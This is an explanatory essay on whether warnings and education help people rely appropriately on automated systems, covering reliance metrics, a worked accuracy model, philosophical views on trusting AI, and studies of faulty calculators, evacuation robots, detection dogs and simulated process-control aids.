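# Do warnings and education change how far people rely on automated systems?

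## What calibrated trust is and how it is measured

Automated systems do work or give advice that people would otherwise have to provide themselves. For example, an autopilot holds a course, a risk score ranks defendants, and a chatbot answers a question about a rash. All of these systems are sometimes wrong, so manufacturers, employers, courts and schools warn people that a system can err, or teach them how it errs. They hope people will then rely on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Since at least the 1990s, researchers have studied how people rely on automation, first with industrial and cockpit systems and more recently with language models, the programs behind chatbots.

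A general warning is a notice that a system can err, with no indication of when, such as the small print under a chatbot's text box. A specific warning is a signal attached to one output or situation where the system is more likely to be wrong, such as a flag on a single doubtful answer. Lessons have the broader aim of teaching AI literacy, which means knowing how AI systems work and fail and being able to use that knowledge when working with one.

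Whether warnings and education work depends on what counts as success. Making people wary of everything a system produces is easy, but it will tend to make their decisions worse if the system is usually right.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review by the human-factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See. They define trust as an attitude: the expectation that a system will help one reach a goal when one is uncertain and could come to harm. Reliance is behaviour, the act of going along with what the system says or does. (Philosophers draw the line between the two differently.)

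People's reliance on advice does not always match their trust in its source. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a client who does not trust a bank adviser but follows the advice anyway because it is the best option available. The client could also trust the adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation. Time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence all affect reliance even when trust does not change, which is why Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

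Calibrated trust is trust that matches how well the system performs on the task at hand. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* (Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll, 2024) describes calibration as the accuracy of the trust judgment, meaning how well a person's beliefs about a system fit what it can do. A crude test would be to ask users how many of the system's next hundred answers will be right, and then count how many are. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) similarly defines over-trust as overestimating the system's chance of success and under-trust as underestimating it. It also considers the user's own chance of success, because the user is choosing between relying on the system and doing the task alone. Someone who would be right 50% of the time alone, and who thinks a system is right 90% of the time when the true figure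 is 80%, trusts the system too much but is still better off relying on it.

Calibrated trust depends on how reliable a system is on the task at hand, which can differ greatly from its overall accuracy. Suppose a system gets 95% of easy questions right and 20% of hard ones, and four questions in five are easy. Its overall accuracy is 80%. A user who expects 80% accuracy on every question is calibrated on average, but underestimates the system by 15 percentage points on easy questions and overestimates it by 60 on hard ones.

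In behavioural terms, over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means doing neither. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called the two failures misuse and disuse in *Humans and Automation* (1997). Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues map those terms onto over-reliance and under-reliance in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025).

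Automation bias and complacency can both lead to over-reliance. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice instead of checking for oneself, as when a doctor accepts a suggested diagnosis without looking at the scan. Complacency is monitoring an automated system less than its failure rate warrants, as when a plant operator stops watching the gauges. A person who rarely checks a system that almost never fails may be allocating attention sensibly, so a low rate of checking cannot be judged complacent without considering the failure rate and the cost of a miss.

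### Counting reliance

The most direct measures are the over-reliance rate, which is the share of wrong advice that people follow, and the under-reliance rate, which is the share of right advice that they reject. Both are needed, because a person who rejects all advice has an over-reliance rate of zero. Researchers do not always report both. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that had measured appropriate reliance objectively. Thirteen reported over-reliance and eight reported under-reliance, so at least five reported over-reliance but not under-reliance.

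The rates can also count coincidental agreement as reliance. When a user and an AI give the same answer, the user may have followed the advice or reached the answer independently. If the user had already settled on the same wrong answer as the AI, the usual count still records over-reliance, although the advice changed nothing.

Schemmer and colleagues ask each person for an answer, show them the advice, then let them revise the answer. They exclude every case in which the first answer and the advice agree, and compute two ratios from the rest.

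- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the user began wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the user moved to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the user began right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the user kept the right answer.

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a person who could always tell a system's correct advice from its errors would score 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues do not expect anyone to achieve this, because some of a system's errors follow no pattern that a person could learn.

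This design measures reliance precisely, but in an artificial situation. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review made people answer before they saw the advice, and hardly anybody uses a chatbot that way. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that the first answer may anchor the second. They re-analysed an image-classification experiment that Tejeda and colleagues published in 2022 and found that people followed the AI less often when they had to answer first. Over-reliance could well be higher in ordinary use than in experiments of this design.

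Other common measures are less useful for judging whether reliance was appropriate, because they don't account for whether the advice was right. The agreement rate is how often the final answer matches the advice, and the switch fraction is how often people replace their first answer with the AI's. Weight of advice, which applies to numerical estimates, is how far a person moves from their first guess towards the advised number.

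All of these measures are harder to apply to chatbots. A long answer may be right in its main claim and wrong in a detail, and the user may accept one and reject the other. A conversation over several turns has no single moment when the user accepts the advice, and advice about a career or a marriage may have no correct answer to score against. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking how much of the output users keep in their final text, planting errors to see who catches them, and recording whether users check anything. These proposals are sensible, but most of the evidence so far comes from tasks with one right answer per question.

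### Why a fall in reported trust does not show better reliance

Asking people how much they trust a system is easy, but their answers are a weak guide even to how often they follow its advice, so a lower score after a warning does not establish that the warning worked. In the experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a scale of trust and intention to believe the system correlated at 0.425 with following its advice, which accounts for about 18% of the variation between people. Participants who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to report lower reliance on the system, so a low score may sometimes come from someone who checks the evidence, though the correlation cannot show whether the checking or the lower reliance came first.

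Reliance can also change when reported trust does not, so a trust questionnaire alone can miss the change. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) had 200 people sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake with advice from a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. Half of the participants also saw which words had influenced the classifier's decision. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without these explanations and 38.9% with them, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Mean trust on a seven-point scale was 4.45 in one group and 4.40 in the other.

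One possible way to measure calibration is to ask people whether their trust is well judged. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea in May and June 2026, each of whom rated a system of their own choosing. The more people trusted their system, the more they believed that their trust matched its performance, and those who believed this reported relying on it more. Rehman calls this belief perceived calibration. A user with far too much trust could give the same answers, and the study did not measure how well the systems performed.

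Even if trust and reliance always moved together, a trust score would not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. The score is a single rating of the whole system, whereas appropriate reliance means following its advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. If trust falls and people follow less of both right and wrong advice, over-reliance falls but under-reliance rises, and the trust score does not show which change matters more.

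### Sensitivity and a general shift towards caution

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how observers pick out a signal from noise, distinguishes sensitivity from the criterion, and a warning might change either. When the theory is applied to automated advice, wrong advice is the signal and rejecting it is the response. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a person tells wrong advice from right. The criterion is how much suspicion it takes before the person rejects advice. Lowering the criterion makes people reject more wrong advice but also more good advice, whereas raising sensitivity lets them reject more wrong advice without rejecting more good advice.

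Experiments on AI advice repeatedly find shifts in the criterion, in both directions. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI that played devil's advocate reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance, whether the AI performed well or poorly. An AI that stated its recommendation outright had the opposite effect. An "analyzer" version reduced both kinds of error when the AI performed poorly, which looks more like a gain in sensitivity.

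Explanations often make people more likely to accept an AI's advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw example-based explanations had higher relative AI reliance than those who saw feature-based ones, meaning they took more good advice. They also gave up more of their own right answers than participants who saw no explanation, which the paper reports as lower relative self-reliance.

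A combined score can hide this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding plain-language explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But there was no detectable difference between how explanations affected people's use of right advice and of wrong advice, and people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%). When most advice is right, following all advice more often raises the combined score.

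Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose a way to measure the distinction. They look only at cases where the person and the AI disagree, and define the reliance level as the share of these in which the person follows the AI. They then compare the person's score with that of an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often but on the best occasions. The gap between the two scores is discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI at the wrong times. The remaining gap, between the ideal decision-maker's score and the best score anyone could reach with the same information, is reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall. A message that changes only how often people follow advice can reduce only reliance loss.

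Their framework also explains how two findings that seem to conflict can both be true of the same data. People working with an AI often score below the AI alone, which suggests that they should follow it more. But their errors often consist mainly of accepting bad advice, which suggests that they should follow it less.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Each question has only one right answer, so a user who rejects the AI's advice when it is right always ends up wrong, while a user who rejects wrong advice finds the right answer half the time.

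| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct by following | Correct by rejecting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 90% | 70% | 72 | 3 | 75 |
| General warning | 70% | 50% | 56 | 5 | 61 |
| Specific warning | 88% | 30% | 70.4 | 7 | 77.4 |

Without a warning, users keep 72 of the 80 right answers. They reject 6 of the 20 wrong ones and correct 3 of those 6. With the general warning, the rates at which users follow right and wrong answers both fall by 20 percentage points. Users correct two more wrong answers but lose 16 right ones. Over-reliance falls from 70% to 50%, and reported trust presumably falls too, but users are much worse off, with 14 fewer right answers overall.

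The example also reproduces the puzzle. Of the 25 mistakes that unwarned users make, 14 come from accepting wrong advice and 8 from rejecting right advice, so over-reliance is their most common error. But they would have scored 80, the same as the machine alone, if they had followed all of its advice. Even with the specific warning, they score only 77.4.

The general rule takes a few lines. Let p be the AI's accuracy and r the recovery rate, the chance that a user who rejects wrong advice finds the right answer. Let f be the share of right advice that users follow and w the share of wrong advice. Then:

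accuracy = p × f + (1 − p) × (1 − w) × r

If a warning lowers f and w by the same amount d, accuracy changes by:

d × [(1 − p) × r − p]

This is positive only if (1 − p)r exceeds p. In the example (1 − p)r is 0.1 and p is 0.8, so an equal drop of any size does harm. With a recovery rate of one half, an equal drop helps only if the AI is right less than a third of the time. With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one always yields the right one, so r is 1 and an equal drop helps only if the AI is wrong more often than right. Schoeffer and colleagues prove a closely related result for the two-answer case. When people cannot tell right advice from wrong and the AI beats chance, their expected accuracy rises in a straight line with the share of advice they follow. Matching reliance to accuracy is therefore a mistake for such people. If the AI is right 70% of the time and they follow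 a random 70% of its advice, they can expect to score 58%, compared with 70% if they always follow it.

When the two drops differ, a warning helps only if the fall in following wrong advice is more than p/((1 − p)r) times the fall in following right advice. Here that threshold is 8, and the specific warning easily exceeds it, with a 40-point fall in following wrong advice and a 2-point fall in following right advice. The threshold rises steeply as systems improve: at 95% accuracy, with the same recovery rate, it is 38. The same warning can therefore be worth giving about a poor system but harmful when a better one replaces it.

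The example slightly overstates the harm of general caution because it assumes that the general warning lowers the rates at which users follow right and wrong advice by the same number of percentage points. By the usual formula, users' sensitivity, or ability to tell right advice from wrong, is 0.76 without a warning, 0.52 with the general warning and 1.70 with the specific one. The general warning has therefore made users slightly worse at this as well as more cautious. If sensitivity had stayed at 0.76 while users came to reject 30% of right advice, they would have followed 41% of wrong advice and scored 61.9, which does not change the conclusion.

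That conclusion can change when some errors do more harm than others, which accuracy doesn't measure. A wrong drug dose that a nurse accepts may be far worse than a good suggestion that she ignores. If an accepted error does c times as much harm as a lost right answer, an equal drop reduces total harm when (1 − p)rc exceeds p. In the example, c must exceed 8. This assumes that when a user rejects the AI's error but then makes their own, their error is as harmful as the one they rejected. If the user's own error does no more harm than a lost right answer, the threshold falls to 4.5. General caution can therefore be the right policy where accepted errors are very harmful, but showing this requires figures for the task in question. Schoeffer and colleagues similarly allow for unequal harms, with a score that can penalise accepting wrong advice more heavily than rejecting right advice.

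### How a warning acts

Whether a warning changes sensitivity or only caution depends on how the user processes it before making a decision. Drawing on research into safety warnings, Okamura and Yamada write that warnings aim to attract attention, elicit knowledge and enable people to comply. For advice from a machine, it helps to divide this process into smaller steps. The user has to notice the warning, understand it, believe it, judge it relevant to the case at hand, and act on it.

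A message that is always displayed can go unnoticed. In an experiment by Okamura and Yamada, 116 participants inspected roads for potholes with a simulated drone, choosing at each checkpoint whether to use its automatic inspection or look for themselves. The automatic inspection was 90% reliable in good weather and 50% in bad. A gauge showed its current reliability throughout, yet participants who had only the gauge kept relying on the drone after the weather worsened. Other groups also received a cue when they were over-relying, such as a red triangle or the words "This choice might not be a good idea." The cues changed what people chose, and one of the cue groups reached significantly higher sensitivity than the group without cues. The experiment does not show whether people had overlooked the gauge or had seen it and thought it unimportant. Messages can also lose their effect through repetition,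 which is known as warning fatigue.

A user can read a warning and still not understand how reliable the system is. "Can make mistakes" is true of a system that errs once in a thousand answers and of one that errs once in five. Giving a figure does not necessarily solve this. Ibrahim and colleagues ask what 85% accuracy on a technical benchmark is supposed to mean to an everyday user.

Whether people believe what they are told about a system depends partly on what they already think. Lucas and colleagues report that people who have not yet seen a system work commonly assume that machines are perfect. Belief is also the step that a trust questionnaire comes closest to measuring, and two more steps follow it.

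A user can sincerely accept that chatbots make mistakes and still see no reason to doubt a particular answer that is fluent and sounds right. A general warning does not help the user judge whether the risk is relevant to that answer. Knowing how the system fails might help, if the user remembers it at the right moment. A specific warning tells the user which answer to doubt, as long as the signal it relies on is actually associated with a higher chance of error.

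Acting on a doubt requires the means to check it, such as time, skill or a second source. A nurse who doubts a dose and can look it up will keep it if it is right and correct it if it is wrong. If she cannot look it up, she can only accept or reject it, and her doubt leads to the general shift shown in the worked example. The recovery rate r applies to this step, and on-screen wording will raise r only if it also points to a way of finding the right answer.

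The success rates of the steps multiply, so if each step succeeded for 80% of the people who reached it, about a third would get to the end (author's arithmetic). An experimenter can test the steps separately by asking people what the notice said, what they took it to mean and whether they believed it, and by logging whether they opened a source. A study that records only the final decision can show that a warning failed, but not at which step.

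## Trust in tools, working dogs and robots

Some philosophers argue that nobody should trust artificial intelligence. This can seem odd, because people already depend on many things that are not human. Climbers hang from ropes, and hardly anybody checks a calculator's answers by hand. These philosophers reply that what people feel towards a rope or a calculator is not trust.

### The argument against trusting AI at all

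In 1986, the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trusting someone from merely relying on them. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen illustrates the difference with a person who walks past his door at five minutes to noon every day. If Nguyen uses this as his cue to go and teach, and the person does not come one day, he may be disappointed but has no grounds for complaint. If the person had promised to knock and did not, he would feel betrayed. Baier took the possibility of betrayal as the sign of trust and held that people can trust only other people. In 1994, Richard Holton similarly placed trust within what he called the participant stance, an attitude one agent takes towards another that includes praise and blame.

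Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) applies the distinction to AI. Ryan was responding to a European Commission expert group that wanted the technology itself, as well as the people behind it, to be trustworthy. On his account, trusting someone to do something involves being confident that they will do it, thinking them competent, and being vulnerable if they fail. AI can meet these conditions. But trust also involves the possibility of betrayal and the assumption that the trusted party acts out of goodwill or a sense of obligation. Ryan argues that AI cannot meet these further conditions, because it feels nothing and cannot bear responsibility for what it does. An owner can be disappointed, but not betrayed, when a computer will not start or a dog left at home tears up the couch.

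Some theorists define trust simply as a prediction based on past behaviour, and AI could meet that definition. Ryan thinks this describes reliance, not trust. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him, but that does not make him trustworthy.

Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. She defines trust as a relationship between peers in which one believes the other's promises without knowing for certain what the other will do, and software is not a peer. She adds that nobody should need to trust an AI system, because engineers can build it so that people know how likely it is to do its task and the humans behind it answer for any damage. Ryan also worries about responsibility, because he thinks calling AI trustworthy helps its makers shift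 the blame onto it.

Other philosophers reject the premise that trust in AI must resemble trust in a person. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (2024) objects that Ryan applies expectations from human relationships to AI without showing that they belong there. *Beyond the algorithm* (2026) describes an alternative from Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp, who define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations. They derive an AI's obligations from the functions its designers intended and those it has acquired through a history of successful performance. An AI could then be trustworthy without having feelings.

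Even if Ryan is right, his argument is not a reason to follow less of an AI's advice. He says that people can rely on AI, and that denying it trust does not mean they should distrust it. Calibrated trust does not require goodwill, so Ryan would presumably call it calibrated reliance without changing the measurements.

The distinction has one practical consequence. A pharmacist who knows that a patient is depending on her may look up a dose she is unsure of, or admit that she does not know. The patient can therefore reason that she would have said something if she had doubts, provided she cares about the patient or feels bound by her duties. A user cannot reason this way when a machine gives no warning, unless testing has shown that it reliably flags its doubtful answers.

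### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

Nguyen accepts that people trust one another in roughly Baier's sense, but he describes a second kind of trust that people can have towards objects. To trust something in this way is to have "an attitude of not questioning" that it will do its job. A novice climber who keeps testing the rope and telling herself that it will hold is relying on it without yet trusting it. An experienced climber gives the rope no thought and can concentrate on the climb. In one training method, novices reach that point by climbing a little above their last anchor, jumping off, and repeating this until falling bores them.

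Trust of this kind can disappear while reliance and beliefs stay the same. After another driver swerved across a country road and hit him head-on, Nguyen could no longer stop worrying about other drivers, though he still relied on them as much as before and would have judged them just as considerate.

Nguyen describes the attitude as two dispositions, one to accept what the trusted thing provides and another to turn away doubts about accepting it. Strong evidence can still overcome this resistance, but the ordinary reasons that would count against a belief under discussion are not enough. He argues that people need this attitude because they cannot check everything, including their own memories. The attitude also explains why some failures feel like betrayal. A collapsing bookshelf is annoying, but faulty steering shocks a driver because she has come to treat the car almost as part of her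 own body.

Nguyen's example of an old climbing rope is a good reason to think that trust in an object is more than trust in the people who made it. The climber wants to know what has happened to the rope since it left the factory, and the manufacturer's good intentions do not settle that. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* takes the opposing view and calls "trusting AI" a metaphor for trusting those who design or use it. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, goes further than Nguyen and holds that people must trust objects, their surroundings and their own senses before they can form justified beliefs.

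Many philosophers find it strange to say that a rope can betray someone. Nguyen allows that the word may be a metaphor, and his account of the attitude does not depend on it. The most useful part of that account for anyone designing a warning is the distinction between doubting a source in general and doubting what it has just provided. He imagines a researcher, Esi, who studies how memory fails and accepts that her own memory is fallible. She still trusts her memory, because she acts without hesitation on what she remembers about when her doctor's appointment is. A chatbot user could likewise pass a quiz on how chatbots fail and then accept every answer a chatbot gives.

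Nguyen's account is less helpful on when this attitude is justified. He warns against technological gullibility, or building new devices into one's life too readily, but does not say how often a device must fail before its user should start to question it. People can stop questioning a chatbot just as they stop questioning a rope, and the attitude itself gives them no way to check whether the chatbot warrants it.

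### What a warning can still say

Much of the disagreement between Ryan and Nguyen is about what "trust" means. They could agree on every fact about an old rope, and presumably both would inspect it before climbing. But the definition matters in a warning, because readers will understand "do not trust AI" differently depending on what they take trust to be. In Ryan's sense, it means that people should not credit the system with goodwill or excuse its makers from responsibility. In Nguyen's sense, it means that they should keep asking whether the answer is right. Some readers will take it to mean that they should not use AI, which neither philosopher recommends.

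Nguyen quotes a much better warning from a trail-running manual by Richard Askwith. Askwith tells runners not to trust wooden structures such as stiles and bridges, or the churned-up ground on either side of them. Because runners often have to step there anyway, he also tells them to slow down for a few strides, find something to hold, and then speed up again. The warning identifies where the usual attitude is dangerous, what to do there, and when to stop worrying.

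A warning about a machine could do the same, but only if somebody knows where checking is worth the effort. Let q be the chance that an answer is wrong, s the chance that a check finds and fixes the error, L the cost of an uncorrected error and c the cost of the check. On average, checking pays when:

q × s × L > c

As an invented example, suppose that an error wastes an hour of work and a check catches four errors in five. If one answer in 20 is wrong, a check saves 2.4 minutes on average, so it is worth making if it takes less time than that. If one answer in 500 is wrong, a check saves less than six seconds. A notice that the system can make mistakes doesn't include any of the four quantities in this calculation. By the same formula, it makes sense for climbers to inspect ropes that hardly ever break, because the loss from a break (L) is enormous and an inspection on the ground takes little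 time.

### Students with a faulty calculator

A calculator comes about as close as any machine to deserving unquestioning trust. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, tested what it would take for students to question one. They gave undergraduates in the United States maths problems and an on-screen calculator programmed to show wrong answers to some of the problems. Nobody warned the students, who believed they were helping to test a tutoring program.

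The researchers counted a student as suspicious on a problem if the calculator showed a wrong answer but she entered the right one, or if she typed the calculation at least twice. In the first study, 120 students had a calculator that added 15% to two of six answers. In the second, another 120 students had one that added 120% to the same two answers and also made two errors of a different kind, such as reversing a sign.

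| Study | Problem | Right answer | Answer shown | Calculator users who became suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,994 − 1,942 | 52 | 60 | 20 of 94 (21%) |
| First | 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 648 | 8 of 109 (7%) |
| Second | 1,994 − 1,942 | 52 | 114 | 53 of 87 (61%) |
| Second | 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | about 1,240 | 16 of 110 (15%) |
| Second | −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | 42 of 72 (58%) |
| Second | 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26 of 99 (26%) |

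Only four of the 120 students in the first study mentioned any suspicion when the researchers asked for feedback at the end. In the second study 47 did, fewer than half.

Students who were better with numbers were more likely to notice errors in all three of the studies that LaCour and colleagues ran. They used the calculator about as often as everyone else, so their advantage was in recognising wrong answers. The wording of the problem sometimes mattered too. Some students had to subtract 1,942 from 1,994, while others had to work out how old a grandmother born in 1942 was in 1994. In the first study, where the calculator's wrong answer was a plausible 60, the wording made no detectable difference. In the second, where it was 114, students who read about the grandmother could compare the answer with a realistic age, and they were more likely to become suspicious. The larger errors did not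 detectably raise suspicion among students who saw only the numbers.

Making students wait four seconds for each answer had no detectable effect, and neither did offering a reward. In the third study, 122 students could win a gift card for doing well. They scored higher on a test of number skills than students in the earlier studies, but they were no more suspicious of the calculator than students in the second study. On the subtraction problem, 53 of the 96 who used the calculator noticed the error. The researchers did not randomly assign students to the study with the prize, so the comparison is rough.

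These students relied on the calculator too much, but their trust was reasonable at first. Real calculators almost never get a calculation wrong, let alone two in six, and the students had no reason to think this one was different. Their mistake was to miss the evidence on the screen. The same mistake matters with a working calculator, because people press the wrong keys, and a student who accepts 3.45 as the product of 0.5 and 0.9 would also accept it after mistyping. Telling her that calculators can be wrong would not help her much with that, but it would help her to know that the product of two numbers between 0 and 1 must be less than 1. LaCour and colleagues tested neither kind of instruction.

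Noticing an error also did little to change later behaviour. Students who became suspicious on the subtraction problem used the calculator about as often on the problems that followed. In the second study, students who had caught one of the inflated answers were not detectably better at catching later errors, although in the third study they were.

### People who followed a robot through smoke

Unlike the students, who mostly failed to notice that anything was wrong, the participants in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) had every chance to notice. A robot first guided each participant to a room, which let them see how well it performed. The researchers then set off fire alarms, released artificial smoke, and watched whether people followed the robot's directions out. Everyone in the main experiment did, including people it had guided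 badly minutes before, although they all could have left the way they came in.

The researchers had not expected this, because in their earlier simulations, which lacked a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had already made mistakes. Complex Events' *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) suggests that the robot may have become an authority figure in the emergency. Alternatively, people may have thought that a robot with a poor sense of direction would still know where the fire exits were, or they may have felt safe enough in a university building to play along. Whichever explanation is right, people may heed evidence of a robot's failure in a computer simulation but ignore it in a smoky corridor, so a warning that works in a simulation also needs testing under pressure.

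Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, said afterwards that it might now be more important to ask how to stop people trusting such robots too much. In World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016), Robinette wonders whether people would leave their babies with a robot if it carried a sign saying "child-care robot". Such a sign would be the opposite of a warning, because it claims an ability that the parents have not seen tested. Wagner has since reported, in a talk at the University of Notre Dame, that people tend to over-rely on robots in virtual reality and physical experiments as well as in simulations. This makes the result of the staged fire look less like a fluke, although the talk describes his own research, not an independent replication.

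### How handlers learn when to believe a dog

Working dogs are a more encouraging example. In 2012 Deborah Billings and colleagues reviewed research on trust between people and animals as a possible model for trust in robots. A detection dog resembles a robot in that it acts partly on its own, senses things its handler cannot, and cannot explain how it reached its conclusion.

Handlers can use test results to judge how far to rely on a detection dog. Trainers hide samples of a drug or explosive in recorded places, add distracting smells and leave other places empty. They then count how often the dog finds a sample, misses one or alerts where there is nothing. Because false alerts count as errors along with misses, a dog cannot pass by alerting everywhere. To certify a team, an assessor runs a similar test on the dog and handler together, and teams retake it periodically because skills fade.

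In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court preferred controlled tests to field records as evidence of a dog's reliability. If police search a car after an alert and find nothing, the dog may have made a mistake, or it may have smelled drugs that were there earlier. In a controlled test, the trainers know which of these happened. Field records also miss most of the dog's failures to alert, since the police seldom search those cars.

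A test can still go wrong if the handler knows, or thinks she knows, where the samples are. In *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011) had 18 dog-handler teams do eight short searches each. They told the handlers, falsely, that in some searches a piece of paper marked the location of a scent. Some searches also contained hidden sausage and tennis balls as decoys. None contained drugs or explosives, so every alert was wrong. NORML's *Drug Dogs More Likely To 'False Report'* (2011) gives the total as 225 alerts.

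In a study of detection dogs, the number of alerts did not differ between conditions, but their locations did, according to a passage quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Drug Detection Dogs*. Handlers reported more alerts at spots marked with paper than at spots with sausage and tennis balls to interest the dogs. NORML, which campaigns for the legalisation of marijuana, was not quite accurate in reporting that dogs gave more false alerts in rooms where their handlers expected to find something.

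The dogs may have picked up cues from their handlers, such as a pause or a glance near the paper, or the handlers may have called an alert because they expected one. Oberbauer has stressed how good dogs are at reading subtle cues, but the two explanations are hard to separate because the researchers recorded the alerts that handlers reported. The size of the effect is also uncertain. K9 Nose Work Blog's *is your k9 nose work dog working you* (2014) describes another study in which handlers' beliefs raised false alerts, but not by a statistically significant amount. A hobbyist's summary is weak evidence, and a small study could easily miss a real effect.

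Even a modest effect would matter to anyone who acts on an alert. If a police officer already suspects a car and her dog then alerts to it, she may think she has two separate pieces of evidence when the alert partly reflects her own suspicion. Testers can guard against this influence by not telling the handler, and preferably anyone else in the room, where the samples are hidden.

Guide dog handlers can develop trust in their dogs by practising with them. The handler decides where to go and gives the commands, while the dog steers around obstacles and stops at kerbs. The two train together before they work alone, and the handler learns what this dog's pulls and pauses mean. She also learns what to leave to the dog and what to do herself. The dog does not know the way to a new dentist, for example, and cannot read a traffic light.

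Instructors also teach the dog to disobey dangerous commands, which trainers call intelligent disobedience. If the handler says "forward" when a car is coming, the dog should stay where it is. The refusal is a very good warning because it is specific and comes at the moment of danger. The handler feels it through the harness and has practised stopping to find out what is wrong. A dog that refused at every kerb would be as useless as one that never refused, because its handler would soon learn to ignore it.

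### Where the comparison with AI fails

Testing works for dogs because their jobs are narrow and their abilities fairly stable. If a dog finds a certain explosive in nearly every trial this month, it will probably find it next month. People ask the same chatbot about tax law, rashes and poetry, and its record on one is a poor guide to how it will do on the others. Its developer can also replace the underlying model without most users noticing. Nguyen makes this point about Google Search, arguing that someone who has built it into her thinking may find that part of her thinking has changed without her knowledge. Bryson's claim that people can know how likely a system is to perform "the task assigned, and only that task" is much harder to apply to a system whose users keep assigning it new tasks than to one with a single assigned task.

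A detection dog signals a find by sitting down beside a suitcase, but it cannot give reasons for its answer. A handler who doubts the dog can learn more from it only by running the search again. A chatbot can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, and the user may count those reasons as further evidence.

Chatbot users could still borrow the trainers' method and ask questions they already know the answers to. A tax adviser could try 50 past cases and count the errors, which would tell her more than any general warning. The method works least well for the people who most need it, because a user who knows nothing about tax cannot check the chatbot's answers about it. The questions such a user can check will tend to have widely known answers, and a chatbot is more likely to get those right than the answer to the obscure question she needs to ask.

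## Operators told that automation can fail and operators who saw it fail

Operators of industrial control systems may be told in training only that the automation is not perfect. Since 2006, the psychologist Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology have published several experiments on whether it helps if trainees also see the automation fail.

### A simulated life-support system

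The participants ran AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The system normally keeps the cabin's oxygen, pressure and temperature within range automatically. Now and then a valve leaks or a sensor breaks, and a red warning light comes on. The operator has to find the cause and order the right repair. If she orders the wrong one, the light stays red. Meanwhile, she has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears, so she cannot give a fault her full attention.

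A diagnostic aid called AFIRA names the cause of each fault and proposes a repair. The operator can check its diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs to see their readings for ten seconds each. For most faults, two to four readings are enough to tell whether the diagnosis is right. The researchers can measure complacency directly by counting how many of the necessary readings each person checked before accepting a diagnosis.

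Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) told 24 people that an automated diagnostic aid could fail, and also showed one group wrong diagnoses during training. That group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012) that five of the 24 participants (21%) followed the aid when it eventually gave a wrong diagnosis in the main session. Five errors are too few to measure how much the training had reduced such errors.

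In a 2006 paper on the same method, the three researchers found that people who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses in training were no more watchful while the warning light was off. They had learned that the aid could misidentify a fault, but they did not guard against it missing one.

In the 2008 study *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey told 23 engineering students that a diagnostic aid could fail and warned them to cross-check it. For about half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training, and an experimenter gave feedback to make sure they noticed. Everyone then worked through 14 more faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

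Manzey and colleagues' 2012 paper includes a larger experiment, with 88 engineering students. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) had already described the experiment, including a warning to every participant that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always check a diagnosis before confirming it. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. It then gave five or twenty correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one.

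| Experiment | Measure | Warning only | Warning and an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues (earlier failures: two missed faults) | Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18.2% |
| | Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| | Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |
| Manzey and colleagues (earlier failure: one wrong diagnosis) | Followed a wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
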